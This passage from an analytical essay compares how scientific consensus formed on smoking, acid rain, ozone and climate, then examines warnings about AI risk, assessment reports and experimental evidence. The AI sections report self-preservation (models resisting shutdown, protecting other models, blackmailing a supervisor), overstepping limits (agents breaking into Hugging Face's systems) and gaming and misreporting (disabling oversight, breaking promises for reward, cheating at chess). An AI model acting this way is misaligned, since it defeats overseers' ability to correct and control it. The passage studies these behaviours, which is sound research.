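Odén could show in 1968 that Europe's rain was becoming more acid because a network of stations had been collecting it since the 1950s. Faragó stresses how much scientists relied on such networks to recognize all three atmospheric hazards. In 1970, twelve years into Keeling's record on Mauna Loa, Bert Bolin and Bischof predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 371 to 378 parts per million in 2000, and it reached 370.

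But a longer record did not reliably bring faster consensus. Thermometer readings went back a century, further than any measurements of ozone or acid rain, yet greenhouse warming took the longest to gain acceptance. England and Wales had counted lung cancer deaths for decades, but pathologists argued that the increase reflected better diagnosis.

A record helps most when it measures the thing in dispute. Keeling needed only two years of Antarctic data to cast serious doubt on the idea that the oceans were removing nearly all the carbon dioxide from industry. Nobody had reliable old measurements of lake acidity, but researchers could reconstruct past acidity from algae in the mud. Records therefore better explain when particular objections failed than why one hazard took longer than another.

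### Whether the rival explanations could be tested

The time between a serious objection and a good test of it varied enormously:

| Objection | Raised | Test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking: patients' memories or the choice of controls produced the link | 1950 | First cohort results, 1954 | 4 |
| Smoking: an inherited factor causes both the habit and the cancer | Late 1950s | Comparison of identical twins, 1996 | Nearly 40 |
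| Acid rain: changes in land use acidified the lakes | Mid-1970s | Sediment from Scottish lochs, 1983 | About 7 |
| Ozone: the Sun or rising air made the hole | 1985–86 | Research flights, 1987 | 1 to 2 |
| Greenhouse warming: the oceans will absorb the carbon dioxide | By 1938 | Keeling's first results, 1960 | At least 22 |
| Greenhouse warming: satellites show little warming | 1990 | Corrections for orbital drift, 1998–2005 | 8 to 15 |

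The ozone theories were the easiest to test. Each implied a different mixture of gases inside the hole, and aircraft could sample the air there in a single season. Rosenqvist's theory about Norwegian farmland could be tested once someone found lakes where land use had not changed. Fisher's inherited factor was much harder to test because he never said what it was, so nobody could measure how common it was among smokers. Cornfield and his colleagues got around this by calculating how common any such factor would have to be.

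Natural climate variation is harder still. It comes from the Sun, volcanoes, slow movements of heat in the ocean and other processes, some of them poorly measured. Researchers needed models to work out the patterns these would produce before they could say the observed warming looked different.

This explanation fits all four cases, but it is somewhat circular. A dispute about causes usually ends when the rival explanations fail, so we would expect shorter disputes where the rivals could be tested. The reason some tests came sooner is more informative. The timing depended on how specific the rival explanation was and whether anyone could reach the place where the predictions differed. It also depended on money, since few sceptics could afford a test such as flying a spy plane over Antarctica.

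### Panels and standards of proof

A hazard can't have an assessed consensus until somebody appoints a panel, so this explanation must partly fit the first of the two lags. The US National Academy of Sciences took up CFCs almost immediately. The European Environment Agency records that an OECD group on air management, which met from 1971, included acid rain in its work. No comparable panel reported on smoking until 1957. Even then there was no agreed standard for showing that a habit causes a chronic disease, and the 1964 committee had to set out its own criteria.

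Having a panel did not guarantee an early attribution finding. American advisers reported on carbon dioxide in 1965, 1977 and 1979, but the IPCC did not make its attribution finding until 1995.

*Learning to Manage Global Environmental Risks* (2001), a two-volume work by the Social Learning Group, is the largest comparative study of the three atmospheric hazards. According to the Belfer Center's summary, it covers acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change from 1957 to 1992 in countries including Japan, the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Hungary and the Soviet Union. It compares how each country assessed and monitored risks, set goals, and carried out and evaluated policies. Umar Karim Mirza, who reviewed the work, counts 37 contributors from nine countries.

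The group asked how societies learn to manage risks, which is a broader question than how long scientists take to agree. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) built on its work in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*. They describe one of its main lessons, that the causes of change in this field are often indirect and take considerable time to show. A researcher who looks only for new laws after each report will therefore miss much of what happened. They also concluded that getting the science right is not enough, because decision-makers have to see an assessment as credible, relevant to their choices and fair to the people affected.

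A case study by Wendy Torrance examines a 1985 climate assessment at Villach, Austria, which transformed the international debate after earlier assessments had failed to. Torrance looked for the reason in the political context as well as the content of the reports. A partly political explanation fits the long gap between the first American reports on carbon dioxide and serious international attention. It does less to explain why scientists themselves could not yet attribute any warming to carbon dioxide.

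### Organised opposition

Organised opposition was probably not the main cause of delay. Ozone had the shortest lag of the four to an attribution finding, even though CFC makers resisted controls for over a decade. The tobacco industry's campaign began in December 1953, 14 years into the 25-year lag between Müller's warning and the 1964 finding.

Opposition to climate science also came late. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes extraordinary pressure on American climate scientists over nearly twenty years, which puts its start in the early 1990s, at least 34 years into the 39 between Plass's paper and the IPCC's finding. After that finding, industry attacked Benjamin Santer, lead author of the attribution chapter, so fiercely that the ozone chemist Neil Harris thought the attacks made later assessors more cautious.

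Acid rain is the best case for this explanation. Britain and other large emitters denied that their sulphur reached Scandinavia, and the American government spent ten years on an assessment that supporters of controls saw as stalling. But the assessment also produced the sample of American lakes that scientists had lacked.

Opponents probably did more to delay laws than to delay scientific agreement, though how much they delayed climate laws is disputed. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* objects to Oreskes and Conway's view that campaigns funded by fossil fuel companies were the main obstacle to stabilising the climate.

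Scientists can also be slow to accept alarming ideas when no industry has a stake in them. Brysse and colleagues give the example of geologists in the 1980s. Many resisted the idea that a meteorite had caused the extinctions at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, partly because they had learned to distrust explanations that relied on sudden catastrophes.

### Do expert panels understate hazards?

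Brysse and colleagues call this habit "erring on the side of least drama". The four researchers, including Naomi Oreskes and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer, later wrote a longer study of it, *Discerning Experts* (2019), with three other scholars. The book covers the American acid rain programme, the ozone assessments and predictions of sea level rise from the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. It draws on archives and 47 interviews with 42 scientists, according to a review by Stewart (2021).

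Oppenheimer's group found no fraud and little reason to doubt the assessments overall. But they concluded that assessors are more likely to understate a threat than to overstate it, partly because they want to speak with one voice. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, the group's summary of the book in Scientific American, gives an example. If most experts think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100, everyone accepts that it could be between 1 and 10. That range becomes the consensus, and the report leaves out the possibility of 100.

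Something like this happened in the IPCC's 2007 report. Glaciers in West Antarctica were changing faster than the models could reproduce, and the assessors could not agree on what would happen next. They published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea level rise by 2100, which assumed the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the same rate, and explained that they had left out any acceleration. Within a few years, some scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

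The wish for agreement could lengthen a lag as well as shrink a number. Imagine a panel of ten that will name a cause only if every member is convinced, and suppose each has a 90% chance of being convinced, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Real panel members talk to one another and change their minds, so the odds are usually better than this. But a unanimity rule can hold back a finding long after most experts have accepted it.

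Scientists also have more to lose from raising a false alarm than from missing a real hazard. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, after measuring very high levels of chlorine monoxide there. The late winter was warm, the ice clouds did not form, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The Arctic did lose a comparable amount of ozone in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell.

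### The case for caution

Some climate scientists think the charge of understatement goes too far. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects their comments on a 2019 article that cited Oppenheimer's group. They point out that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade, somewhat more than has occurred. Alexis Berg of Harvard agreed that ice had melted faster than early predictions, but he attributed this to how little anyone then knew about ice sheets.

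Brysse and colleagues acknowledge the high forecast of 1990, but argue that ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions, whereas later IPCC reports were mostly accurate or too low. For instance, the 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a model that leaves out a process that melts ice will give too low an estimate even if its makers are willing to report alarming results. Similarly, the ozone models missed the Antarctic hole because they lacked the chemistry that occurs on ice clouds. The interviews are better evidence of deliberate restraint. Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said both underemphasized the more extreme possibilities.

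Stewart mainly criticizes *Discerning Experts* for making sweeping claims about science and policy from three cases. All three hazards were also real, so someone who studied assessments of false alarms might find the opposite bias.

Caution prevented some mistakes. Scientists now reject Callendar's explanation of the early twentieth-century warming. If a panel had endorsed it, the cooling after the 1940s might have discredited the whole theory that carbon dioxide warms the climate. In the early 1970s scientists suspected that supersonic airliners and the space shuttle were the main threats to ozone, but Faragó notes that neither would have released enough pollutants to explain an extensive loss. Panels that doubted acid rain was killing forests across Europe were closer to the truth than the newspapers.

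Brysse and colleagues accept that putting the burden of proof on new claims is "probably a good thing" for science, but they object to applying the same standard when a delay could do serious damage. By statistical convention, scientists guard more carefully against believing in an effect that isn't there than against missing a real one. For a dangerous pollutant, missing a real effect may be much worse. The 1964 committee missed two, cancers of the bladder and oesophagus.

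A panel can report a finding before it is certain. From 2001 the IPCC attached probabilities to its findings on the causes of warming, so it could call a conclusion "likely" years before it called it a fact. If earlier panels had done the same, some of these lags might have been shorter without any loss of rigour.

### What four cases can show

No amount of care with the histories can separate six explanations using four hazards. Suppose each explanation could be scored for each hazard, from *x*₁ for the delay before harm to *x*₆ for organised opposition, and that the lag were simply

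lag = *c* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆,

where *c* is a basic waiting time and each *w* is the number of years that an explanation adds per point. The four hazards supply four equations, and there are seven unknowns. If any set of weights fits the lags perfectly, infinitely many others do too, including some in which organised opposition explains most of the difference and some in which it explains none.

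The date of a warning may also matter as much as anything on the list, and greenhouse warming may have had the longest lag largely because Plass published so early. Its lag to attribution was 25 years longer than ozone's. Plass published in 1956, 18 years before Molina and Rowland, while the IPCC's finding came only 7 years after the Ozone Trends Panel's. The findings on acid rain, ozone and warming all came between 1988 and 1995. Clark and colleagues report that two or three international assessments of these problems appeared every year from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s, and by then all three fields had satellites, better computers and about thirty years of measurements. Faragó adds that post-war pollution took roughly the same time to push each problem past a critical point.

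Subject to those limits, the histories best support two explanations. Scientists agreed sooner when the signal stood out clearly from natural variation, and when someone could test the rival causes early. Comparisons within the smoking and ozone histories add support for signal strength, because most other things were equal. The delay before harm appears comes third, and it matters mainly for hazards first predicted from theory. There it overlaps with signal strength, because harm that has barely begun is also hard to detect. Organised opposition has the least support as a general cause of slow scientific agreement, though acid rain may be an exception.

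## How old are the warnings about AI, and what have assessment bodies found?

Warnings about AI combine several claims, and the evidence for them differs so much that each needs its own dates. Three of them concern what AI systems themselves might do:

- *Misalignment*: trained AI systems can acquire goals that nobody intended, break instructions and deceive people.
- *Loss of control*: people could become unable to direct, constrain or stop capable AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision.
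- *Extinction*: such a loss of control could kill most or all of humanity.

Misalignment could be real even if the other two claims are false. A system may ignore an instruction and still be easy to switch off. People could also lose control permanently and survive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes dystopias and the marginalisation of humanity among the possible results.

Misuse is different from loss of control. A person who uses AI to attack a power grid or make a pathogen has harmful goals of their own, and the AI may be doing exactly what they asked. The two overlap when someone deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat as one way control could be lost.

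### Six warnings

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. He took the idea from Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a satirical novel published in 1872, the same year as Smith's book on acid rain. In the novel, people destroy the machines before the machines take control.

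In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He argued that a learning machine might act too fast for people to see what was wrong and step in, so they would have to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". For example, a machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation.

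I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, explained in 1965 how machines might far surpass human intelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He said little more about that condition, and he opened his paper by arguing that human survival depended on building the machine soon.

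In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that systems with very different goals would tend to take the same dangerous steps towards them. One of his examples was a robot built only to play chess. Nobody tells it to protect itself, but it can't win games while it is switched off. Suppose it expects to win *W* games if left running, and there is a probability *q* that somebody will switch it off before it plays any. Preventing this is worth *qW* games, so a robot that maximises its wins will do so whenever

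*qW* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of wins that the effort costs. If *W* is 1,000 and *q* is 1%, it would give up almost 10 wins to stay on. The same reasoning favours making copies of itself, gathering resources and stopping people from changing its goal. The argument assumes that the robot really does maximise in this way, and that nobody has managed to build in a reason to accept being switched off.

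The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into an argument about extinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make it kind. Nearly every goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and resist interference. A system far more capable than people might gain an advantage they could never reverse, and they could die because it had another use for what they needed to live. Tests might not reveal the danger, because a weak system with a harmful goal would do best by behaving well until it was strong.

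In 2016, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues published the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It described accidents that could happen with existing kinds of AI system, and left superintelligence aside. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover its camera. The paper sorted these accidents into five problems and proposed experiments on each. To study side effects, researchers could give an agent a simple task in a simulated room full of vases and see whether it learned to avoid breaking them without being told to.

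### Which was the first credible warning?

The six differ in how well they meet the rule for a credible warning:

| Warning | Harm named | Could anyone test the mechanism at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines take control | No |
| Wiener, 1960 | A machine pursues the wrong purpose too fast to stop | In principle, with game-playing programs |
| Good, 1965 | Mentioned only as a condition | No |
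| Omohundro, 2008 | A system resists shutdown and seizes resources | Not with the systems of the day |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Extinction | Only some of the steps |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents from badly chosen goals and rewards | Yes |

Turing's lecture doesn't meet the rule, because it gave no testable mechanism and wasn't published until decades after his death. I. J. Good resembles Callendar, who had a mechanism but expected it to benefit people.

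The warning about misalignment could be dated to 1960 or 2016, making it either 66 or 10 years old by 2026. The better date is 1960, because the rule requires only a testable mechanism. Wiener named a harm and a mechanism that applies to any machine pursuing a purpose somebody gave it, and a researcher could have tested it by giving a learning program a slightly wrong score to maximise. The case for 2016 is that Wiener relied largely on analogies, proposed no such experiment, and wrote about machines very different from today's neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of data. A strict reader could say that a draughts program is a different cause from a neural network, just as the 1971 warning about supersonic aircraft did not count as a warning about CFCs.

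For loss of control, the best date is 2008, when Omohundro explained why a system might resist people's attempts to stop it. Wiener had explained in 1960 why people might react too late. Someone who thinks a machine that is too fast to stop is already out of control would choose 1960 here too.

The extinction claim may never have had a credible warning in this sense. Researchers can test whether AI systems resist shutdown or behave better when watched, but nobody can safely test whether such behavior would lead to extinction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. If a partly testable argument is enough, the warning dates from 2014, when Bostrom's book made the fullest early case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, had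 published a shorter one in 2008.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, chaired the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025. The full edition had 96 contributors. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel.

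*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the main passage on loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report*. That passage describes "broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to pose this risk", but wide disagreement among experts about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a "modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high potential severity".

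Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The United States nominated a member of the first advisory panel but is not listed for the second. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what to include.

On misalignment, Bengio and colleagues write that existing systems "sometimes behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers and users". They describe two causes. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as Wiener feared. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but the answers did not improve. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

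The same source also reports laboratory cases of models disabling simulated oversight and making false statements about it, but adds that these models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

They define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This is narrower than the 2025 Singapore Consensus's definition, which includes people passively handing decisions over to machines. The severe kind would require a system that is capable of undermining control, has a tendency to do so, and works somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In symbols,

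P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(tendency, given capability) × P(opportunity, given both).

The writers give no numbers for these three probabilities, but invented ones show why experts can reach such different estimates. Someone who puts each probability at 70% gets 34% overall, while someone who puts each at 20% gets 0.8%, about a fortieth as much. Estimating the probability of extinction from loss of control would mean multiplying by at least one more probability, so the result can't be higher than the probability of loss of control.

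Experts disagree about all three conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that some doubt AI will ever have the necessary capabilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The writers don't endorse either view.

They also concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because agents kept losing track of long tasks. They based this on evidence from before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. By a later UN estimate, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, a 3.3- to 8-fold increase per year. The conclusion therefore applies to the systems of 2025 and may not hold for those of late 2026.

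### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel's mandate covers scientific consensus and disagreement but excludes military uses and policy recommendations. The Assembly appointed 40 experts for three years. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that there were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

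The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Its members describe the report as a "broad consensus" but do not expect every member to endorse every point. At the United Nations launch briefing, Ressa called it "the minimum we all agree on". The Panel published a further brief on a particular incident that September.

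The Panel is more direct about misalignment than the International AI Safety Report. The Panel states that "AI models are capable of active deception" and that people increasingly observe this in practice. It finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and writes that "evidence is accumulating of cases where they already violate them".

The Panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* lists a warning that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". The Panel does not give a probability of losing control or describe how much experts disagree about it.

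The preliminary report warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it does not mention human extinction, and its first example is the misuse of AI for fraud, cyberattacks and biotechnology. The co-chairs went further in a United Nations (2026) press release. Ressa spoke of risks "to our species", and Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Shein presents a version of Bengio's remark as the Panel's conclusion, but the report's own statement about guarantees covers only whether agents follow instructions.

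### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore organised meetings in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out the results of the second meeting. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

The contributors agree that AI behaviour that undermines human control is now "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. They also point out that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to check whether the supervision works. But this is a consensus about what is urgent to study, and the 2025 edition noted that experts did not agree on how likely loss of control is. The contributors were not appointed to judge all the evidence, so they do not count as an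 assessment body.

### How the procedures compare with the IPCC's

Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis proposed in 2024 that an international AI panel involve policymakers, as the IPCC does. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they also wanted it to cover AI's benefits so that more countries would take part. The UN Panel covers benefits but leaves policy to a separate meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bengio told the launch briefing that people familiar with the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries had recommended this separation. Governments approve those summaries line by line, which lets them weaken the wording but also makes the findings harder for them to reject later. Governments do not endorse the UN Panel's findings in this way.

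Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes gathering evidence from forming a consensus about it. The IPCC does both. Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through argument instead of voting. When they can't agree, they express the uncertainty on a standard scale or set out the competing interpretations. Outside experts review the drafts several times, and the IPCC publishes a full assessment about every five years.

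Bommasani, who helped write both editions of the International AI Safety Report, considers it the best summary of the evidence but not a way of forming consensus. He proposed using NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that over 16,000 people attended in 2024, to form consensus. Many attendees work for AI companies, which also help fund the conference. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. Even with such rules, the conference would need to appoint a smaller group to weigh the evidence, or the result would be closer to a survey.

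He wrote before the UN Panel existed, and the Panel partly fills the gap he described. Its members had to agree on a text, but Ressa said they wrote it in about a month and a half. They left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards.

The AI assessments also give no probabilities comparable to the IPCC's for the causes of warming. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, say part of the difficulty is that AI systems do such varied work that nobody can list the main ways they might fail. Nuclear engineers can make such a list for a reactor and combine the probabilities. Researchers have also not agreed on the best way to model AI risks. If an AI panel called loss of control "likely", it would be relying mostly on its members' judgement.

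The three AI documents are not independent of one another either. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sat on the Singapore steering committee. At least four other members of the UN Panel contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and the Panel cites the 2026 edition. Bengio has also taken a public position, as lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). That would have disqualified him under the rule Surgeon General Terry used for the 1964 smoking committee, which excluded anyone who had taken a public position on the question. The American acid rain committee of 1981 is a closer precedent, because its members included Gorham and Odén, who had already warned about acid rain. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent critics of extreme AI scenarios, also contributed to both full editions of the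 International AI Safety Report, so its findings did not come only from people who were already alarmed.

### What the assessment bodies have affirmed

| Claim | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Affirmed for existing systems | Affirmed, including deception |
| Loss of control | Possible future risk; experts disagree about its likelihood | Growing risk; reliable methods of control lacking |
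| Extinction | Some experts find it plausible, others do not | Not mentioned |

The misalignment claim had reached a first assessed consensus by February 2026 at the latest. Both bodies say that AI systems sometimes break instructions and mislead people. The evidence for this behaviour is stronger than the evidence for its causes. The coin experiment shows an agent learning the wrong goal, but when a large language model makes a false statement, it is harder to tell whether it has a lasting goal of its own or is responding to something in the prompt.

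The loss-of-control claim has not clearly reached that point. The UN Panel mainly found that a safeguard is missing and did not predict what will happen without it, although it arguably affirmed the claim by describing a growing risk that current oversight cannot manage. The 1976 ozone panel and the Charney group both predicted an effect and estimated its size. Neither AI body has said under what conditions people would lose control, and in February 2026 some experts still thought such a loss implausible.

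The International AI Safety Report presents the extinction claim as a view that some experts hold, without affirming it, and the UN Panel's preliminary report neither supports nor rejects it. The Panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

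## Has there been a decisive observation for AI risk?

In the four histories, disputes ended after measurements or experiments took away the doubters' main argument. The most persuasive of these did well on four tests, and the weaker evidence shows why each test matters:

- *Independent measurement*: the satellite record that showed little warming stood until other researchers checked it.
- *Rivals that predict something else*: the 1987 flights could decide between three explanations of the ozone hole because each implied different gases.
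- *Repetition*: a single study of smokers could have been a fluke, but seven that agreed were much harder to dismiss.
- *Relevance to the disputed claim*: Keeling's record settled the argument about rising carbon dioxide, but not the one about warming.

The evidence about AI comes from laboratory experiments and, since the summer of 2026, from a serious incident at OpenAI.

### Do models resist being shut down?

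Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would try to avoid being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues tested something close to this on thirteen language models, in a study that Thorstad examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. Schlatter's team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

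An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the results:

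| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because the researchers counted any delay as a failure, even if Gemini only tried to save its work. Their experiment was a good test of rival explanations. If Gemini had a drive to survive, threatening to replace it should have made it resist more, but it complied every time under that threat. The researchers concluded that it had been trying to finish its maths and that unclear instructions explained the rest of its resistance. In a third of the failures in the first version of the experiment, Gemini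 also wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

The model could still fail sometimes even though it complied in all 1,000 runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the experiment can't rule out a rate that high. At a million runs a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures a day.

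One reader replied under the DeepMind post that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the behaviour to worry about. Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted for the same reason. On this view, clear instructions outweigh the model's reason to resist but don't remove it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. Another commenter answered that a model could reason this way about one task without having learned a general habit of protecting itself.

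The reply is right about the theory, but the experiment still gives little evidence of a general tendency to resist shutdown. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown in Schlatter's study would have caused no harm, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer. To support a claim about catastrophic risk, researchers would need evidence that systems resist shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe. A system with several goals, including respect for what people want, might well allow the shutdown in that case.

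Fortune (2026) reports that another DeepMind team had found that scheming in such tests almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Later experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz removed this cause of doubt. Their prompts contained no such language, but models still sometimes protected other models from shutdown. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with before. One explanation the researchers gave, according to a second article in Fortune (2026), is that the models may have been copying the way people protect one another.

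### Are the tests too contrived?

In a simulation by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4 read invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies in various scenarios. Models from every company sometimes chose blackmail, spying or other harmful acts, according to a summary by Anthropic reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

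Twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute thought such studies had the same faults as research on ape language in the 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The anecdote was striking, but nobody had worked out how often such a phrase would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

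*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) found similar problems in AI research. The blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal, so the result could not show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is hard to dismiss. But the chess researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, and some of these may just have been bad moves.

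Summerfield and colleagues also proposed a control in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered, nobody would see that as evidence of a danger to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down might be doing the same thing in a more frightening scenario.

These are good criticisms of the blackmail study as evidence of how models usually behave. They are less damaging to it as evidence that a model can resort to blackmail at all, since one clear case is enough to show that. Summerfield and colleagues did not dismiss the danger, and they asked for better experiments with hypotheses and control conditions.

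### An experiment with controls

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, no one can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

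Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of o3 from early and late in one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents to change what they believed. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

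Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The researchers ran this about 300 times for each copy:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
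| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds ratio that Doll and Hill's data gave for smokers works here too. For the late version it is

(0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68,

compared with about 2 for the early version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

The late version might have absorbed the documents better, or become more responsive to authority of any kind. The researchers checked this with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and European law against one another in pairs. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed much less. This difference should not have appeared if the model had only become better at learning from documents.

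The method has some weaknesses. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the rise was smaller and less certain. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. It did better with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by another group, Redwood Research. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

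This is the best laboratory evidence of a cause of misalignment, because the rival explanations led to different predictions, which mostly failed. It is weaker on repetition and independence. The rise during training was seen in a single run, on short tasks and without the safety training that a released model receives. Only OpenAI has those versions of o3, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. A model that breaks a promise in a programming exercise is also still easy to switch off.

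### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told the agents to do so.

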